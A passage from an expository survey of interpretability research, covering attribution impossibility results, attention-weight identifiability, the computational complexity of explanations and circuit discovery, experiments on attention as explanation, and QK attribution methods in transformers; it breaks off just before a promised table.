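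Suppose two models each take a single number as input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range and keeps rising beyond it. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the actual input and keeps falling. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the change in output, which is 1 for both models. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

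Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the actual input and any score, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with exactly that behaviour and that score. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let the specificity be the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

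specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores guarantee nothing better.

Ordinary neural networks are expressive enough for the theorem to apply, but text fits its assumptions less well. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. When people explain a text by deleting words, each word has only two values, present and absent. The theorem as stated does not cover this case, although the example of "not good" shows that the same mistake is possible.

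A worst-case theorem might also matter little if training rarely produced the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the networks was a language model, so it remains uncertain how large the problem is for transformers.

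They recommend instead deciding on the exact question and running the model enough times to answer it. For a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten inputs matter, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. The simplest questions about text need fewer runs, since testing the deletion of one particular word takes one extra run. But a prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of tokens and about 10³⁰ subsets, so checking every subset is infeasible.

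*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, and retraining can produce two equally good models, one relying more on the first input and the other on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different input first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must place one input above the other. The proof assumes nothing about the type of model, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean 4. Someone explaining one fixed model can avoid the conflict by giving up stability, but then cannot present the ranking as a fact about the data.

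### Different attention weights, same output

Attention weights are part of the model's computation and not a later approximation, so they seem to avoid some of these problems. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that very different weights can lead to the same output.

Suppose a head attends to four tokens with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted average of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. A reader would conclude from the first set that the head relied mainly on the first two tokens, and from the second that it relied mainly on the last two, even though the rest of the model would compute the same thing in both cases.

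This happens because the first two value vectors add up to the same total as the last two. Such coincidences are unavoidable once a text is long enough. If a head has value vectors with d entries and attends to n tokens, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to shift weight between tokens without changing the result. Value vectors in BERT and GPT-2 small have 64 entries, so the problem is unavoidable from 66 tokens onward. A head whose value vectors have 128 entries and that attends to 1,000 tokens allows at least 871 independent shifts. Small enough shifts keep every weight positive, as required.

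Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. BERT's middle layers seem to attend heavily to a marker that separates sentences, but this peak vanished from the effective attention because the marker tokens contributed nothing to the result.

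Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof. A head can produce only some tables of weights, because it computes its scores from query and key vectors that are also short. For each of a set of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they generated 1,000 alternative tables, none of which the head could have produced with its 64-entry keys. They concluded that attention weights are unique more often than Brunner and colleagues thought, but not always.

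The correction matters a lot for whether the head could have attended differently and produced the same result. It matters less for whether a large weight means a large contribution, because the part of the weights that cancels out has no effect on the output, whether or not the head could have produced different weights. Neither result shows that attention weights are useless in practice, which has to be tested by experiments that alter these weights in trained models.

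### How long it takes to find an explanation

Some explanations are well defined but very slow to compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

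*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these ideas to test the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. It imagines a journal where a machine-learning system accepts or rejects papers, and an author who asks why the system rejected hers. The editor could tell her the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. He could also give a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever its other features, such as being over ten pages long with a font smaller than 11 points. Or he could tell her what share of papers with certain features the system accepts.

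Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can merge again. Perceptrons are linear models that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Multi-layer perceptrons are neural networks that resemble a transformer's MLP layers but have no attention. The table shows their results.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
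|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to acceptance? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

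A coNP-complete problem reverses the "yes" and "no" answers of an NP-complete one, so a counterexample that proves a "no" is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and researchers consider them harder still.

Neural networks are the hardest type of model to explain, or tied for hardest, on every question. Barceló and colleagues also prove, using a finer measure of difficulty, that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Linear models are easier than decision diagrams for finding the shortest sufficient reason, but harder for counting. This is more precise than the assessment by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who rated linear models and decision trees alike.

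The results measure how much computation it takes to explain a model, which may differ from how hard the model is for people to understand. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision diagrams, yet people can easily read a small diagram. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

### Explanations for realistic inputs

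A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other inputs, including unrealistic ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. Fixing certain pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of a zero or a one. But the tree may answer "1" if the remaining pixels show part of a cat, so the fixed pixels are not a sufficient reason.

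An obvious remedy is to ignore unrealistic images, which requires a second model, a detector, to identify them. An explanation then has to hold only for images that the detector accepts as realistic. Amir and colleagues prove that the whole task is then at least as hard as explaining the detector. For the decision tree alone, a program can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels in polynomial time. Finding one for the same tree becomes NP-hard if the detector is a neural network.

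LIME explains a language model's output by deleting words from the input at random and measuring how the output changes, but the shortened inputs are often fragments that nobody would write. Restricting the test to realistic text would require a model of realistic text, and the best ones available are large language models. Using one to improve an explanation would add a second opaque model to the first.

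### Searching for circuits

How much computation an explanation takes is also a question for circuits, which are sets of a model's components rather than its inputs. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied this search in a 2025 paper on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite it among several works showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. They also build on one of its more encouraging results, which concerns quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues defined these as circuits that perform the task and contain at least one component whose removal would make them fail. Their algorithm finds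 one by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about eight tests for 144 heads.

A quasi-minimal circuit may still contain many unnecessary components. To leave only necessary ones, a researcher can remove components one at a time, keeping each removal that does no harm and starting again until nothing more can be removed. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests this takes grows with the square of the number of components, reaching up to about 10,000 for 144 heads. The resulting circuit may still be larger than it needs to be. Suppose a network computes u − v + w, where u and v are always equal. Removing u alone or v alone changes the output, so both seem necessary, but removing them together changes nothing. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps both, although the smallest possible circuit contains only w.

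### Worst cases and trained models

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then a proof of NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm can explain every network in a class. It doesn't show how hard it is to explain a particular trained network. These proofs typically construct networks that encode a difficult puzzle, and there is no obvious reason that training would produce such networks. Programs also solve many practical cases of NP-hard problems quickly, and an explanation slightly larger than the smallest one may be good enough.

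Given these proofs, any claim to have a fast method that always finds the shortest sufficient reason for any neural network is still almost certainly wrong. A method probably has to give up speed, guaranteed exactness or applicability to every network. Worst-case results also should not be dismissed too quickly, since SHAP did little better than chance on ordinary trained networks in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

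Hadad and colleagues tested how far exact methods can go in practice. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, but it may fail on inputs just outside the sample. The team instead linked each circuit to the full network and gave both the same image. They then used a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to show that the two outputs stay close for every image within a small distance of the originals. The table compares circuits they found by testing on sample images with circuits they proved correct in this way.

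| Network's task | Components | Sample-tested circuits that held for all nearby images | Average size, sample-tested | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
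| Recognizing everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sample-tested circuits took less than a second each to find, but most failed on some image almost identical to one they had passed. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. The choice of ablation made a similar difference. Of the circuits found by replacing the other components' outputs with averages, between 33% and 63% still matched the network across the full range of values those components could take for nearby images.

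The guarantee is loose. For digits and everyday objects, it allowed the circuit's logit for the right answer to differ from the network's by up to 2, which on its own changes the odds of that answer by a factor of about seven. For traffic signs, it allowed a difference of up to 5, which changes the odds by a factor of almost 150.

All four networks are tiny compared with language models, and none uses attention. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. The traffic-sign network, the largest, has about 270,000, judging by its layer sizes, and GPT-2 small has about 450 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to work on larger ones as verifiers improve. Text would also require a different definition of nearby inputs, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

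The proved circuits also grew when the researchers asked for a stronger guarantee, a problem that faster verifiers would not solve. When they let every pixel in the digit images vary by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. When they doubled the allowed variation for the aircraft network, the average circuit contained 7.9 of the network's 8 filters. Circuits this large hardly simplify the networks they are meant to explain.

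## Experiments on attention weights as explanations

Attention weights seem to offer a ready-made explanation, because the model already computes them and a program can display them as shading over words. Gilpin and colleagues assumed that the weights reveal which information passes through a network. In 2019, two groups used networks simpler than transformers to test whether the heavily weighted words are the ones that determine the prediction.

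### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with BiLSTMs. These are recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer weighted these vectors, and the network made its prediction from the weighted average. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical notes, answering questions about news articles, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

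If attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. Gradients and deletions agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in τ on average.

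If attention weights explain predictions, different weights should also lead to different predictions. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and found weights that emphasized "was" instead but produced the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

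They then searched each text for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had the diagnosis, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telling words.

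### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and asked only whether its weights correctly ranked its input vectors. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the rest of the network again. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

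In one set of models, the last attention layer assigned a weight to each sentence of a document. In about 8% to 12% of documents, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the model's decision but removing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the decision. This may be partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

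Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They repeated the test with items ranked by gradients. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The number of removals was also often large. Some models weighted hundreds of words, and changing the decision could require removing even words with small weights.

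Attention did much better in models without such mixing, where it ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Similarly, when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Both results point to mixing as the cause. A BiLSTM's vector for "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so the weight on that vector doesn't apply to "waste" alone.

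### Trained baselines and the meaning of "explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients and deletions but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. The network reduces an average film review of 179 tokens to a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

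Some of the tasks were poor tests because the network did not need attention to do them, so altering its attention weights showed little about attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the weights to be equal and retrained the network, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the copies' weights already differed considerably, which makes the altered weights for those patients less striking.

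To find alternatives that a real network could produce, they trained a second network a to imitate the predictions of the original network b while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far apart the two models' predictions ŷ are, the second measures how far apart their attention weights α are, and λ sets how much the second term counts. On film reviews, the imitator's weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by 0.014 and it was just as accurate. Alternative weights therefore exist even under this stricter condition, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

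Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They imposed different sets of weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured the network's F1 score.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
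| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task. The imitator's weights did worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks and matched the original weights only on the anaemia task, where training had not moved them as far away. Ordinary attention weights evidently contain information about which words matter for a task. But because the test uses a second network, it does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words.

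Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Alternative weights do not make a heatmap less plausible, and only studies with people can measure plausibility. They thought their own results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

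The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training procedure to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did not produce different attention weights. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so preserving its output may be harder than preserving a single probability.

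### What applies to transformers

None of the three papers from 2019 tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace tried the formula that transformers use to score positions, with similar results, but only in a single layer on top of a BiLSTM. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads might behave differently. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past each attention layer, so a word can affect the output without receiving much attention. The percentages from 2019 are therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 or Claude.

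The likely cause of the failures applies to transformers. Attention weights explained predictions poorly when the network had already mixed information from different words, and in a transformer every layer after the first receives input that is already mixed. For long texts, Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same result.

Newer experiments on transformers fit this account. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, where input positions correspond to whole numbers. The positions for 11 and 13 received the most attention. But replacing activations one position at a time showed that 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head examined. The position for 11 was not among the ten with the largest effects.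 Attention correctly indicated that prime numbers mattered, but it did not show which primes mattered most.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. On average, the model attended no less to the words "Do not" when it failed. Their share of attention was 0.006 in both failures and successes, and the forbidden word's share was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures are averages over all heads, so averaging could have hidden a difference in a few important heads.

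### Following attention through the layers

Since a vector in a later layer no longer represents one token, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing attention back to the input. Their main method, attention rollout, averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one table W. Because the residual stream also carries each position's old vector forward, rollout counts half of the new vector as coming from attention and half as coming from the position itself. It then multiplies the tables for all layers:

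Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I,  R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁

Here I is the identity matrix, which assigns each position entirely to itself. The entry of R for two positions is the sum over all paths between them through the layers, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good." and predicts the sentiment at the full stop. The table gives invented weights on the three tokens, in order.

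| Layer and position | Attention weights | After adding the carried-over half |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, full stop | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, full stop | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

In the second layer, the full stop gives "good" eight times as much attention as "not". But by then the vector at "good" has already taken in a lot from "not". Rollout gives "not" a total of

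0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265

The same calculation gives 0.295 for "good" and 0.44 for the full stop, so the two words count almost equally.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by the measured effect, and compared this ranking with attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, did about as well at 0.70. It is much slower on long texts because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

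The improvement nearly disappeared in a realistic model. For a version of DistilBERT that classifies film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout ignores the contents of the value vectors and everything the MLP layers do, and it assumes the half-and-half split rather than measuring it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still uses the method, treats its results as an approximation of the path of the model's internal vectors.

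Rollout has two more problems in models that generate text. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so rollout favours the beginning of a text, and Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for this. Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image models, so it cannot show why a model chose "Mary" and not "John". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and reported a precision of 23.1 for it on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which alters attention and measures the effect on the output.

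### Counting the size of the vectors

A second repair stays within a single head, where a large weight may contribute very little if the value vector is short once the matrix O has transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what the head actually adds:

‖aᵢⱼ O vⱼ‖

If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, its contribution has length 0.4. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 4 has a contribution of length 0.8, twice as much.

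This resolved a puzzle about BERT, whose heads often give very large weights to the marker that separates sentences. Earlier researchers had found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The marker's large weight and short vector largely cancel, so attending to it seems to be a way for a head to do almost nothing. Effective attention, the measure from Brunner and colleagues, had pointed to the same conclusion.

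Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through the length of their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity. Attention weights had almost no relation to rarity, so a heatmap of them would not show this effect. In a German-to-English translation model, contribution lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than weights did.

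Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel when the head adds them. A long vector may also have no effect on later layers if it points in a direction they don't use. Norm-based analysis gives a better estimate of how much a head moved from each position, but it doesn't show how the rest of the model used it.

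### Why a head attends to one token

Even a perfect measure of contributions would leave out a large part of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question by attending to option B and copying the letter, the attention weight shows where the letter came from but not how the model chose B over A and C. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention* (2025) that their biggest remaining question about attention was why models attend where they do.

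The difficulty is that a head's score for two positions is a single number. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break this number into parts by using internal features, which they get from sparse autoencoders. Suppose the vector at the attending position i is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the vector at position j is a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ. Since the score is the product of a query and a key, it expands into one term for each pair of features:

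qᵢ·kⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (Qfₘ)·(Kgₙ)

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Together with terms for a constant and for whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to capture, they add up exactly to the score. The researchers list all the terms by size.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features stood out in the score for "Sue". With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

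| | Key feature: follows "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature: "Mary"** | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| **Query feature: name of an aunt or uncle** | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The head's total attention score for "Sue" is 5.2. It comes from two separate factors, and their interaction barely affects it. An attention weight of, say, 0.9 would not show either factor.

### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

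Given the simpler prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph (a diagram of how internal features influence one another) showed a strong direct link from the token "Sally" to the output "Sally". But the graph was built with the attention weights taken as given, so its explanation amounts to the claim that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

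QK attributions supplied two missing steps. First, some heads at "Sally" attend back to "Aunt", because features for a first name match features for a title that comes before a name. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally", because it matches queries for both names in general and names of aunts or uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of the heads involved. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, partly because later heads compensated for the ones they changed.

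The multiple-choice prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. At the end of the prompt, a feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The heads also had a weaker tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. Weakening the "correct answer" features at B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer, which supports this account. But the researchers could not trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because what the sparse autoencoders missed obscured the earlier steps.

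In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash, whereas the researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The raw weights would show only that the colour attends to "banana" in both cases, but in different heads.

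### Scores and competition

QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Explaining why a head attended to token B may therefore require knowing why it did not attend to token A. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including negative ones that reduce attention, but they had no automatic way to find the important ones and had to inspect them by hand.

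Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), started from a question that includes the competition. When a head attends to a token, what is the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest part of the residual stream they write to, without which it would not have done so? To answer it, they split a head's query and key matrices into pairs of directions:

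qᵢ·kⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

Each direction uₖ on the query side pairs with a direction vₖ on the key side, and σₖ gives the pair's strength. The directions come from the head's own weights, so the method needs no sparse autoencoder. Franco and Crovella use the term "signals" for what earlier components write in these directions. By following signals backwards from head to head, they can trace a circuit for one prompt after running the model once.

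The first version replaced the softmax with a simpler measure, which compares a token's score with the average score of all the others. That average can be low even when one of the other tokens scores much higher. For example, if a token scores 2, another scores 5 and nine others score 0, the first token is well above the average of the rest, 0.5, but its softmax weight is only about 0.04.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this with a method called ACC++. It estimates how much each signal affects the actual attention weight, then removes the most important signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average number of connections in a circuit fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Many connections in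 the older circuits were apparently unnecessary for explaining where the heads attended.

These circuits also changed with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they depended strongly on which name came first, so a single circuit for the whole task may combine several mechanisms. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals in words and tested whether each description distinguished real examples from random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Passing this test means only that a description does better than chance.

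### Testing for a chosen property

The methods so far take whatever features or directions they find and then try to name them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, go the other way and begin with a property that a person has chosen. They collect queries along with keys that match the query on that property and keys that don't, keeping other things equal. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

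ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Anything common to both groups cancels out, and the main directions of ΔC show where the head encodes the property. In small models built with known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for them all. When the head had too little room, the properties overlapped in superposition and the method could not separate them.

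Lee and colleagues applied this to the open-weight models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, Llama was given a list of items in boxes, such as jam in box Z, and had to output the box that held the jam. Attention heads found the box partly by its place in the list, which took up 2 or 3 directions, and partly by the identity of the item, which took up 9 or 10. Exchanging both kinds of information between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while exchanging the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

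This method also shows how much it leaves unexplained, since it splits each score into a part for every chosen property and a remainder. The remainder was not zero in Lee and colleagues' example, and in another task some attention did not move after the exchange. However, researchers have to know what to look for. They could use the method to confirm that a head uses list order, but it would not have led them to the pairs of heads that check whether bananas are yellow.

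### One head on many texts

All these accounts concern one prompt or a narrow family of prompts, and a head may behave quite differently on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text, alongside its QK attributions. Earlier work had identified one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line. The head also turned out to link the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word. It attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that was not apparent from its attention patterns or its QK attributions.

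The head that selected the multiple-choice answer had a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, whether the text is a quiz, a dialogue or a set of labelled examples. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess because they had no description precise enough to test against every example.

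A third head attended to things that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, when one of them was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In an ordinary passage about a trip to Zambia, however, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A heatmap would have highlighted "a" without explaining why. Jain and Wallace had suspected the same problem in BiLSTMs seven years earlier, and these interventions show it in a commercial language model.

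Luger and colleagues still examine one pair of tokens at a time, so they cannot find rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". ACC++ accounts for competition for a single prompt, but it does not produce a general rule of this kind either.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to imitate an attention layer using many small features. When they restricted each feature to one head, the imitation needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. If so, no single head's weights would show those behaviours. Luger and colleagues suspected this too, but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

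## Experiments on how depth spreads a decision across layers

An explanation of one attention head accounts for only a small part of a model's output, because later layers combine what the head adds with the outputs of other components. A preference for "Mary" over "John" may therefore form over many layers. Researchers have studied this by removing layers, swapping them, and reading the residual stream before the last layer.

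### Counting the routes

At each layer, information can pass through any one of H heads or bypass them through the residual stream. A model with L layers therefore has (H + 1)ᴸ routes from input to output. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, without counting MLP layers or the choice of token positions. For Kimi K3, the formula gives a 185-digit number.

The routes come from multiplying out what the layers do. If one holds the attention weights fixed and ignores the MLP layers, the final stream is

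x_L = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A₂)(I + A₁) x₀

where Aₗ is the sum of the heads in layer l, and I leaves the stream as it is. Expanding the brackets gives one term per route. Kamath and colleagues found it hard to divide an influence among the routes for this reason, and so limited paths to one layer at a time.

Even when there are many routes, only a few may matter, because each route's contribution is a product, and products of small numbers shrink quickly. The table gives the total strength of all routes through a given number of heads in GPT-2 small, assuming that every head passes on the same fraction of what it reads and that no contributions cancel.

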